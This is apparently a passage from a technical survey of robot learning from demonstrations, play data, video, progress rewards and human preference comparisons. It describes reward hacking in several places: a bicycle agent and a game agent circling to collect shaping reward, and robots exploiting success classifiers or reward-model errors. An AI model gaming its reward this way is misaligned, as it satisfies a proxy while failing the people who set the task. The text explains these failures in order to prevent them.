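These results come from 2020 simulations with three training runs per method, and the kitchen robot received object positions as numbers instead of images. Still, they show that a large collection of skills can be a burden without a guide to which ones suit the situation. Later methods built on this. According to *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024), ASPiRe learns separate priors from different datasets and weights them for the task, while SkiMo predicts the result of each skill so that the robot can plan ahead.

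### Using play with relabelled goals

Goal-conditioned learning lets a person ask for a result directly, without training a high-level policy on a reward. It trains a policy π(a | s, g), which chooses an action a given the current state s and a goal state g. Play recordings don't include the operator's goals, but every stretch shows one way to reach the state where it ended. The learner labels that end state as the goal and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led to it. Even a short recording of 1,000 states gives 499,500 examples, one for each pair of an earlier and a later state. To use the policy, a person supplies a picture of the result they want, such as an open drawer.

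A policy that receives only the goal cannot represent all the ways an operator reached it. Play-LMP, the method of Lynch and colleagues, therefore adds a code for how to reach the goal. As *PLATO* (2022) describes Play-LMP, the encoder turns stretches of one to two seconds into "latent plans", which the policy decodes into actions. The objective is close to OPAL's, except that the prior receives the goal as well as the first state. *PLATO* itself cuts the recording around the robot's interactions with objects, so its stretches can be longer and vary in length.

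Relabelling makes every end state a goal, including ones nobody wanted. If an operator once dropped and broke a cup, that part of the recording becomes a demonstration of how to break a cup. A goal picture also shows only the end state, so a picture of a cup on the table doesn't show that the robot should stay off the rug on the way there.

### Reading off a policy for a new reward

Forward-backward representations can handle such rewards. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from a quantity that doesn't involve reward at all, the *successor measure*. It counts how often a policy π will visit each state and action in future, with later visits discounted:

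M_π(s, a, s′, a′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′ | start with s, a, then follow π).

Once these counts are known, the value of an action under any reward r is a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ M_π(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′).

In the cup example, ignoring discounting, the direct route visits the rug twice and delivers once, so its value is 2 × (−1) + 10 = 8. If the owner buys a more precious rug and the penalty rises to 3, the value is 2 × (−3) + 10 = 4. The visits don't change, so nothing has to be relearned.

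However, a different reward may call for a different policy, which makes different visits. Touati and Ollivier therefore learn a whole family of policies, one for each code z, together with their visits. They approximate the visits by a product of two learned lists of numbers,

M(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′),

where ρ is how often the training data contain each state and action. The forward part F describes where the policy leads from here, and the backward part B describes how a state can be reached. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

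Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′, a′) B(s′, a′) r(s′, a′).

The sum is the average, over the recorded data, of B times the reward. Using this average as the code z gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z. Each policy is trained to take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. It therefore takes the best action according to its own values, which makes it optimal for r if the approximation is exact. A designer who wants the cup on the table and the robot off the rug could also set z directly, as B for the delivery minus some multiple of B for each rug state.

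The approximation loses information about the reward because z has a limited number of entries. Touati and Ollivier note that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. About 100 entries were enough for their navigation tasks, although small details of the reward became blurred. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) that an exact representation needs at least as many entries as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Some error is therefore unavoidable in any large environment, though the earlier guarantee that the loss is proportional to the approximation error still holds.

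Zheng and colleagues also found that training can fail to converge, because the policies depend on F and F depends on the policies. Their simpler variant learns only the visits made by the recorded behaviour. For a new reward, it picks the action that would be best if the recorded behaviour continued afterwards. In the log with the chair, continuing after either route was worth 3.5 on average, so the detour is worth 3.5 and the route over the rug is worth −6 + 3.5 = −2.5. The variant therefore chooses the detour, and then the table. It could miss a route whose reward comes only after several unusual choices in a row. Even so, it outperformed the original by 24% on average across ten simulated control domains, with no training on the new rewards.

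### Inferring the missing actions in video

All of these methods need recorded actions, which most video lacks. VPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, fills them in with an *inverse-dynamics model*. This network looks at the frames before and after each moment and predicts which keys and mouse movements came in between:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), compared with a policy's π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where o stands for a video frame and T is the last one. The task is easier than cloning, because the later frames show the result. If the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left, and the network doesn't need to know why.

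Baker and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They paid contractors to play Minecraft and recorded their actions, which gave 1,962 hours of labelled play.
2. They trained the inverse-dynamics model on this play. On held-out recordings, it predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly.
3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours, the figure in the Dreamer 4 comparison. A filter removed segments with logos, faces or other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours for training.
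4. The inverse-dynamics model labelled these 70,000 hours, and a policy cloned the inferred actions.

Far less labelled play might have been enough. In a smaller test, giving the inverse-dynamics model more than 100 hours of labelled play hardly improved the cloned policy. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 100 hours at about $2,000.

The cloned policy could chop trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. It was more useful as a behavioural prior. Baker and colleagues first fine-tuned it on videos of the early game, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. As in SPiRL, a penalty kept the policy close to the pretrained one. The agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, while human players with the same goal made one in 12%. An agent trained from scratch earned almost no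 reward, and a pretrained agent without the penalty never got past the first few items, probably because it lost skills before it needed them.

VPT's prior is over single actions, and a prior of this kind did poorly in SPiRL's kitchen experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why it worked for VPT, but VPT had far more data, and its network could use past frames to continue a behaviour already under way.

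### Human video and robots

Minecraft videos don't record the player's keypresses, but the agent can make those same keypresses. When someone cooks in a video, their movements have no matching robot motor commands. One approach uses video only to learn how to represent images. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that R3M, which learned from first-person video, raised success at handling objects by over 20% compared with training from scratch.

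More recent work treats the human hand as if it were another robot. *EgoVLA* (2025) trains a model to predict people's wrist positions and hand shapes in first-person videos, then converts these predictions into movements of a robot's joints. The model performed well on a range of tasks after training on a small set of robot demonstrations, but it doesn't work on a robot without them. The videos also need annotations of the hand's position. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) removes the need for annotations supplied with the videos. It trained π₀, an earlier relative of π∗0.6, on four large video collections. This worked better than training from scratch or using LAPA, a method that learns its own codes for the actions in a video.

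Human video seems to help most when a model has already learned from varied data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), fine-tuning on human recordings brought larger gains when the earlier training was more diverse. Diverse training alone was not enough for a task with eggs, and the robot improved only with human recordings of that task.

*EgoWAM* (2026) reports that training one policy on human and robot actions together can make the robot perform worse, because it learns movements its body can't make. The alternative is to have the model also predict what will happen next in the scene. What it learns from this can transfer to the robot, since a cup tips over in the same way whether a hand or a gripper pushes it. With this extra prediction task, more human video helped more consistently than it did with copying alone, in both familiar and new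 settings.

### Common skills and wanted skills

The training objectives for skills reward a model for giving high probability to whatever the data contain. The model therefore favours common movements over rare ones, regardless of how useful they are. For example, if operators often paused to think, the model learns to treat standing still as a likely skill.

Pertsch and colleagues measured the effect by mixing random movements into the data for a block-stacking robot. The robot stacked 3.5 blocks on average with clean data, 2.0 when half the data were random and 1.0 when three quarters were. The best alternative method stacked 1.5 with clean data, so the skills were still useful when half the data were random. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) also used half-random kitchen data in *Skill Preferences*. They picked out the skills worth learning using feedback from a simulated human on a tenth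 of the recordings.

A prior can also make the robot less likely to use a rare skill that the new task needs. If the prior gives a skill probability p, a policy that always chooses it receives a penalty of α · log(1/p). With α = 1, the penalty is 0.7 for a skill that people used half the time and 4.6 for one they used 1% of the time. The robot can still learn to use the rare skill through practice if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but it has to try the skill first.

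Even with better data, these methods would need a reward or a goal. The kitchen robot received a reward for each completed part of the task, and VPT's agent received one for each item. Forward-backward representations need a reward to calculate z. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* that this kind of pretraining is done without regard to the later task, and they use people's comparisons to choose z.

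## How do demonstrations become a measure of progress?

The easiest rewards for people to supply come at the end of a task, once the cup is on the table or the drawer is open. A learner may never reach that point. Suppose each attempt takes a robot a minute and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding by luck. After 1,000 attempts, or nearly 17 hours, there is still a 37% chance that the robot has received no reward. Even a success doesn't show which actions helped. Basic Q-learning passes the reward back one step at a time, so the robot may have to reach the goal many times before its first action gains any value.

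Demonstrations can provide smaller rewards along the way. Adding such rewards is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily teach the wrong behaviour.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

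Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a smaller example. A bicycle moves along a row of places towards a goal with a reward of 100, and every move subtracts 1. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. The designer could instead use a potential that rises by 3 with each place closer to the goal, so that a move away subtracts 3.

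| Reward | Move towards the goal | Move away | One move each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With a bonus of 3 for approaching | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| With a potential | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus, the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so with unlimited time it can earn more than 100 without arriving. It loses 2 on the same round trip with the potential, as it did originally.

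*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack the potential form. It also proves that any change without this form, apart from rescaling the original reward, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a game agent that, as in the bicycle example, went round in circles, in this case instead of finishing a racecourse. It suggests demonstrations or a little human feedback as remedies.

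### Staying close to a demonstration

The potential form makes shaping safe, but someone still has to choose the potential. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, calculate it from demonstrations. Their robot also receives the true reward, which can be as sparse as a single payment at the goal. The potential of taking action a in state s is

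Φ(s, a) = max exp( −‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ ),

where the maximum is over all states s_d in which someone demonstrated the same action, and σ sets how far the influence of each example reaches. If every state variable runs from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, the potential is 1 in a demonstrated state, 0.98 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.54 at a distance of 0.5. An action that nobody demonstrated has a potential of zero everywhere. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the guarantee for potential shaping extends to this version. A poor demonstration can therefore slow the robot down, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

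The learner can also use the potential as its first estimate of the Q-values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts this way makes the same updates as one that receives shaping rewards, if both have the same experience.

Brys and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. A single demonstration of 128 steps made learning much faster, although 5% of its moves were random. Cloning with a decision tree came close to the best policy only with the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, but with those it did better than shaping. The tree smoothed out the random moves, while the potential encouraged the agent to copy them.

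In a Mario game, they used one run from each of four demonstrators, whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. Shaping sped up learning even with the lowest-scoring demonstrator. However, the method needs tuning for each task. In Mario, using the potential only for the initial Q-values worked better than also adding shaping rewards. *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared the method with shaping based on inverse reinforcement learning, which could cope better with bad demonstrations.

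This potential keeps the robot near the demonstrated path, but it is as high at the beginning of the path as at the end. It also needs a sensible measure of distance between states. This is easy to define for the position and speed of a cart but harder for images, since two pictures of a kitchen can differ in almost every pixel because someone switched on a light.

### Using time as a label

The order of the frames in a successful recording indicates progress toward the goal. If the recording has T frames, frame t can be labelled t/T, so the labels rise from near 0 to 1. If the task is to pick up a cup, a network that learns to predict these labels from images will give a higher score to a cup in the gripper than to a cup on the counter. The labels require no human annotation, and the method works on video without recorded actions.

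*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that grew out of this idea. A method from 2021 predicts how near each state is to the goal and turns changes in this prediction into rewards. VIP (2023) learns to represent images so that the distance between the current image and a picture of the goal reflects how reachable the goal is. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes LIV as learning such values for goals given in words as well as pictures.

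Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress when the demonstrator pauses. Suppose someone carrying a cup stands still for 3 seconds of a 10-second recording. The frames look the same, but their progress labels rise from 0.4 to 0.7. A network that sees one frame at a time will learn the average, about 0.55. A network that sees the whole video could learn that standing still is progress. Backtracking causes a worse error. If the person puts the cup back on the counter to move a chair, the labels keep rising, and a robot that learns from them could earn reward for putting the cup back.

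A network may also learn to count frames and ignore what they show. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts text and images. When they gave it robot videos and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame, it tended to answer with steadily rising numbers, whether or not the robot succeeded.

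Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives the model a video's frames in random order, so the model has to judge the progress in each frame by its content. The prompt identifies only the first frame, which the model needs because many videos would look equally plausible backwards. GVL needs no training, though the prompt can include solved examples.

Ma and colleagues measured the rank correlation between predicted progress and the true order of the frames, which is 1 if the two orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated. On RT-1, a dataset of robot demonstrations, the average correlation was 0.74 with GVL and −0.08 when the model saw one frame at a time. On 250 harder household tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example of the same task.

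They then used the change in GVL's score between frames as the advantage in advantage-weighted cloning. Compared with ordinary cloning, the robot did better on four of seven real tasks, worse on two and equally well on one. It succeeded in 57% of its 70 attempts with the weighted method and 54% of its 70 with ordinary cloning, a difference too small to mean much. The two tasks on which it did worse also had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, because the overhead camera showed too little detail. A designer could therefore check the correlation on a few good recordings before relying on the scores.

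### Making failures by rewinding

Successful demonstrations contain few examples of progress being lost, but a robot that is still learning often loses progress. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates such examples by playing part of a video backwards. Reversed frames of a robot grasping a cup look like the robot dropping it. If a recording has 10 frames and the reversal starts after frame 6, the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The model also learns to predict zero progress when the video doesn't match the instruction.

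The model was trained on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, along with roughly 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. To test the rewards, Zhang, Luo and colleagues had the model score failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, but only 0.56 without the rewound videos. When they gave the model the position of every frame, it tracked progress in successful demonstrations better, but the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, probably because the model had learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed. A good score on successful demonstrations alone can therefore be misleading.

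ReWiND improved policy success much more than GVL did. On eight new simulated tasks, robots that practised with ReWiND's rewards reached a success rate of 79%, about twice that of the best alternative. Robots rewarded only for success stayed near zero. On a real two-armed robot, one hour of practice with ReWiND's rewards raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the best alternative from the simulations, average success rose from 8% to 10%.

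These robots still needed a person to reset the scene and signal success. ReWiND also did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. The model gave poor scores to a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate, in which the sponge was often hidden from the camera.

ReWiND's reward is the predicted progress itself at every step, plus the bonus for success, so it does not have the potential form. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stays at 90% progress forever would earn 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. Finishing at once would earn 1 plus the bonus and end the attempt, so the bonus would have to exceed 89 to make finishing worthwhile. Limits on the length of an attempt would lower this figure, and the robots did learn to finish in these tests. If progress were used as a potential instead, waiting at 90% would earn 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step.

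Rewinding can also produce impossible videos, such as water flowing up into a jug. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that these should do no harm, because the robot will never encounter such scenes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn in their survey that implausible failures can introduce cues that a learner exploits. For example, a model could learn to lower its score when water flows upwards and still fail to detect a real spill. The 0.82 shows that rewinding helps overall, but not whether it helps with tasks like pouring.

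### Recognising success

A learner can train a classifier on examples of success and use its output, rather than time, as the reward. The simplest version separates pictures of finished tasks from other pictures. It gives little guidance at first, because every state far from the goal may score close to zero.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach et al.) trains a classifier to predict future success. Suppose a robot will get a cup onto a table in two steps, and the cup will stay there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the score is 0.9² = 0.81 now, 0.9 after the next step and 1 once the cup is on the table. The score rises as the robot approaches the goal, although the examples show only finished tasks.

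However, a classifier can accept a state that only looks finished. If all the example photographs show the table from above, a cup held just over it may look the same as a cup standing on it. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores highly, so the robot may learn to hold the cup there, especially if it sometimes knocks the cup over when letting go. GRACE's phone-timer reward had a similar fault, because it did not require the timer to be running.

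One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier with the robot's own states as negative examples, as the 2018 method VICE does. The more often the robot holds the cup over the table, the lower that state scores. But the robot's real successes also become negative examples, so their scores fall too, as in GAIL. Another remedy is to ask a person about the states where the classifier is uncertain. This takes less effort than labelling every state, but it misses states that the classifier wrongly accepts with high confidence.

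Ma and colleagues found that false successes can be common. They collected 1,000 attempts at each of six simulated tasks from a policy that succeeded roughly half the time. When they asked the model directly whether each video showed a success, only 33% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. Policies cloned from the accepted attempts were often worse than policies cloned from all of them.

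GVL shuffled the frames of each attempt and accepted the attempt if the model could put them roughly back in order. Failed attempts tend to contain repeated or irregular movements, which make the order harder to recover. Of the accepted attempts, 71% had succeeded, or 85% when the prompt included one solved example. Training a policy to imitate only the accepted attempts worked better than training it to imitate every attempt. The test could still accept an attempt that goes smoothly but stops just short of the goal.

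### Newer general-purpose models

Several models from 2026 are designed to judge progress on many robots and tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 models that watch a whole attempt and rate its final progress from 1 to 5. Its own 8-billion-parameter model, trained for this purpose, had the lowest average error at 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.902 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking varied a lot between datasets. On one, RoboReward's model had an error of 0.890 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.495. On a set of two-armed tasks, the error of RoboReward's model rose to 1.394.

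*TOPReward* (2026) needs no reward training. It shows a video-language model the attempt so far and uses the probability the model assigns to the task being complete as the progress score. The paper reports that this works much better than earlier training-free methods on open models, and that the passage of time alone does not explain the scores.

Other models predict changes in progress. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine compare images from before and after an action and estimate how far the action moved the task forwards or backwards. Putting the cup back on the counter can then receive a negative score. But small errors add up. If the model overestimates each change by 0.01, its total after 100 steps is too high by 1, which is the whole range from start to finish.

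A model that judges single images accurately can still misjudge progress through a long task. When a robot has to move several cups, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first, so the model needs to track how many cups have been moved. Zhang, Wu and colleagues recommend that models keep a record of finished, pending and undone subgoals. Designers can also reduce errors from uneven pace by having people mark the main stages of a task and spreading the progress labels between those marks. In the cup recording, a mark at each end of the pause could keep the label constant while the person stands still.

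Many tests of progress models use successful demonstrations in which progress only rises. These tests can't distinguish a model that tracks progress on the task from one that measures elapsed time. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) offers a benchmark for attempts that go wrong and then recover. Accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that an accurate model may be too slow or too noisy to control a robot, while a reward with poorly calibrated scores may still help the robot learn.

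Failed attempts are hard to label with progress percentages, because a robot that drops a cup halfway across the room has no finishing time to count back from. Judging which of two failures was better is often easier, so Robometer, another recent model, learns from comparisons of whole trajectories as well as from progress labels on individual frames.

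## Why do demonstrations and comparisons complement each other?

People can compare behaviour they couldn't perform themselves, but each comparison provides little information. A demonstration provides more, though only about behaviour the person can perform.

### Learning from comparisons in a loop

Because a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, preference-based reward learning usually runs as a loop. In the version from Christiano and colleagues, the steps are:

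1. The current policy acts, and the system records its trajectories.
2. The system cuts short clips from these recordings and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The person picks the better clip in each pair, and the system stores the answer.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the policy under the new reward model, and the loop begins again.

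These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps practising while the person watches clips.

Repeating the loop matters because a reward model trained only on clips of early, clumsy behaviour may be wrong about the states that a better policy reaches. If it gives a high score to a cup held just above the table, as a success classifier might, the policy will learn to hold the cup there. The next clips will show this, and the person can prefer one in which the cup stands on the table. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training improved performance and prevented the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Like DAgger, the loop collects feedback on the states that the learner reaches, but the person only has to choose a clip.

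To decide which clips to show, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the answers, then picked the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and it made performance worse in some tasks.

This method used about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier experiments but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole trajectories. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach simulated agents to do a backflip or drive with the flow of traffic, both of which would be hard to specify with a formula.

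### What each kind of data can show

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. Suppose a reward has ten weights, each with 16 possible levels. There are 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ combinations, so a learner would need at least 40 comparisons to identify one, even with ideal questions and no mistakes. A demonstration of 100 steps, with four possible actions at each, could carry up to 200 bits. Much of this may concern the person's habits instead of the reward, but the learner still gets evidence from every step. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives this difference as the reason robots should choose their comparison questions carefully.

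Demonstrations are limited by what the person can do, as the joystick user's choppy path showed. People may also want a robot to behave differently from how they do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, *Do you want your autonomous car to drive like you?*, which found that people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they did. A car that inferred its reward from their driving would learn the wrong style, however skilled they were. When people compare two clips of the car, they can judge how they want it to drive, although these judgements can be biased too.

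### Choosing from different sets of options

Combining the two kinds of data requires a common way to interpret them. The noisy-choice model provides one by treating a comparison as a choice between two clips and a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues call this framework *reward-rational choice*.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. In their comparison, one route crosses the rug, the other avoids it, and both end at the goal. If a person picks the route that avoids the rug, the robot learns that they dislike steps on the rug, but not whether reaching the goal matters to them. A demonstration of the same route is also evidence about the goal, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

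The framework extends to human behaviour that isn't a trajectory by using a *grounding*, which specifies what robot behaviour each of the person's options stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off could instead have done nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot carrying on with its plan. The robot can therefore treat the person's choice as a comparison between these two trajectories.

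If the choices are independent once the reward is known, the learner can multiply their probabilities:

P(r | all choices) ∝ P(r) · Πᵢ P(choiceᵢ | r, optionsᵢ).

Each kind of data can have its own rationality coefficient β. For someone who steers badly but judges well, the learner can use a low β for demonstrations and a higher one for comparisons.

### How much does the rug matter?

We can work through this for a robot whose reward is

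R = −steps − w · rug tiles,

where w is the penalty for each rug tile. The robot considers w = 0, w = 3 and w = 10 equally likely and assumes β = 1.

A person demonstrates a 10-step detour around the rug. For simplicity, suppose the only alternative was a direct route of 6 steps, including 2 rug tiles. The detour has a return of −10 whatever w is, and the direct route has a return of −6 − 2w. The probability of choosing the detour is about 2% if w = 0, 88% if w = 3 and almost 100% if w = 10. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the robot's new beliefs.

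The robot then asks the person to compare two more routes. One takes 18 steps and avoids the rug, while the other takes 8 steps and crosses 2 tiles. The person chooses the shorter route. The probability of this choice is almost 100% if w = 0, 98% if w = 3 and less than 0.01% if w = 10. The robot multiplies its belief in each value of w by the probability for that value, and again divides by the total.

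| Penalty per rug tile | At first | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| w = 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| w = 10 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The demonstration shows that the person cares about avoiding the rug, and the comparison limits how much. In the demonstration, they took 4 extra steps to avoid 2 tiles, which suggests that avoiding a tile is worth at least 2 steps to them. In the comparison, they refused to take 10 extra steps to avoid 2 tiles, which suggests that avoiding a tile is worth at most 5. Of the three candidates, only w = 3 is between these limits.

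More demonstrations in the same room would separate w = 3 from w = 10 only slowly, because both make the detour the better route. After ten detours in a row, the robot would still give w = 3 a probability of about 22%. The comparison worked better because it offered a trade that is worth making under one value of w but not the other.

### DemPref

Palan and colleagues used this division of labour in a method called DemPref, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The robot first uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward, then asks comparison questions to refine it. Palan and colleagues explain that a robot learning from comparisons alone takes a long time to find the right region of possible rewards, but makes quick progress once it has.

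DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If Φ(ξ) is the list of a trajectory's total feature counts and w is now the list of weights, the belief after the demonstrations is

b(w) ∝ exp( β_D · w · Σ Φ(ξ_D) ) · P(w),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations ξ_D. A low β_D makes demonstrations count for less. In the rug example, β = 0.1 for the demonstration would have lowered the probability of w = 0 only from 33% to 23%, instead of to 1%.

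This formula simplifies the calculation in the rug example by not dividing by the scores of all the available options. This can lose information. The detour has a return of −10 for every value of w, so without the division, the demonstration would not have changed the robot's beliefs.

Next, the robot has to choose which questions to ask. An older method, *volume removal*, favours questions whose possible answers are equally likely according to the robot's current belief. However, Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing two identical clips is optimal by this standard, because the robot can't predict which clip the person will pick, even though the choice is meaningless.

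They instead choose the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ].

Here H is entropy in bits, and the average runs over the robot's current belief about w. The first term measures how unsure the robot is of the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. With identical clips, both are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. After the demonstration in the rug example, the robot can hardly predict the answer to the question about the 18-step route, but the person finds it easy, so the gain is 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94 bits.

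Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, when any speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. Asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would halve the range if they could answer reliably, but they would barely notice the difference.

The robot can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. It stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

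### Why start with demonstrations?

A robot that has already received a demonstration can choose better questions. If it would ask exactly the same questions with or without seeing the demonstration first, the order of the data does not affect its final belief, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

Suppose the robot in the rug example could also ask a person to compare a 14-step route that avoids the rug with an 8-step route that crosses 4 rug tiles. The answer would distinguish w = 0 from the other two candidates.

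| Question | Information gain before the demonstration | Information gain after it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 steps, or 8 steps with 4 tiles | 0.90 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 18 steps, or 8 steps with 2 tiles | 0.88 bits | 0.94 bits |

Without a demonstration, the robot would ask about the 14-step route. If the person then demonstrated the detour, the demonstration would mostly repeat what their answer had already shown. If the demonstration came first, the robot would instead ask about the 18-step route, and the answer would distinguish w = 3 from w = 10.

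Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking comparison questions provides at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. They separate the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers add. For any given demonstrations, the answers add at least as much when the questions are chosen using those demonstrations as when they are chosen without them.

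The theorem assumes that demonstrators follow the noisy-choice model, that their demonstrations don't depend on the robot's questions, and that the robot chooses questions by information gain. For a single question, the second part of the proof follows directly, because the robot picks the best one available. When the robot asks several questions, it still picks only the best next one each time, which may not produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions this way has no theoretical guarantee, so the theorem is less secure for a long series than for one question.

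The theorem's measure of information also assumes that the behavioural model is right. If an aggressive driver wants a timid car, their demonstrations would give the robot a confident but mistaken starting belief, which the later questions would have to correct.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks in which a robot received one ideal demonstration either before or after answers to up to 15 questions. They repeated each test 100 times with different rewards. The learned weights were consistently closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first, though the differences were small. Having a demonstration at all made a much larger difference, especially with few questions.

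Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot learn a reward in grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells. At each of ten turns, the robot requested either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever was expected to rule out more of the remaining possible rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons were better later. The simulated people made no mistakes, and the robot treated a demonstration as taking no more effort than a comparison, which probably favoured demonstrations.

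### How many comparisons does a demonstration save?

Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration could replace in three simulated tasks. They gave one robot a single demonstration and 10 comparisons, then counted how many comparisons another robot needed to learn the weights equally well without a demonstration.

| Task | Comparisons with one demonstration | Comparisons alone |
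|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. Extra demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for landing the spacecraft. For driving, three were better only with fewer than 10 comparisons. With the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for the arm. Several poor demonstrations can make the robot more confident in the wrong weights, so it needs more comparisons to correct them.

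They also tested DemPref on a physical Fetch robot with 15 participants who had never used the system. The robot had to bring its gripper close to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Participants gave demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. Each participant trained the robot once using Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In simulation, these amounts of data had given similar accuracy.

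Participants then watched both robots in rearranged scenes. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future training, and both differences were statistically significant. The robot trained by IRL often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, it had learned too high a penalty for approaching the block, and in one test scene the block was closer than it had been during training. Bıyık and colleagues expect that more careful features and more varied training scenes would have fixed this.

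Many participants struggled to steer the arm, which put IRL at a disadvantage because it had only their demonstrations to learn from. The study therefore shows that comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations. It didn't include a robot trained only on comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the one demonstration contributed. Participants also didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions, and one participant found the questions hard to interpret.

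These questions came from volume removal. In a separate study with the Fetch robot and two simulated tasks, participants found questions chosen by information gain significantly easier to answer. However, Bıyık and colleagues cite 2021 work by Habibian and colleagues suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into underestimating what the robot has learned.

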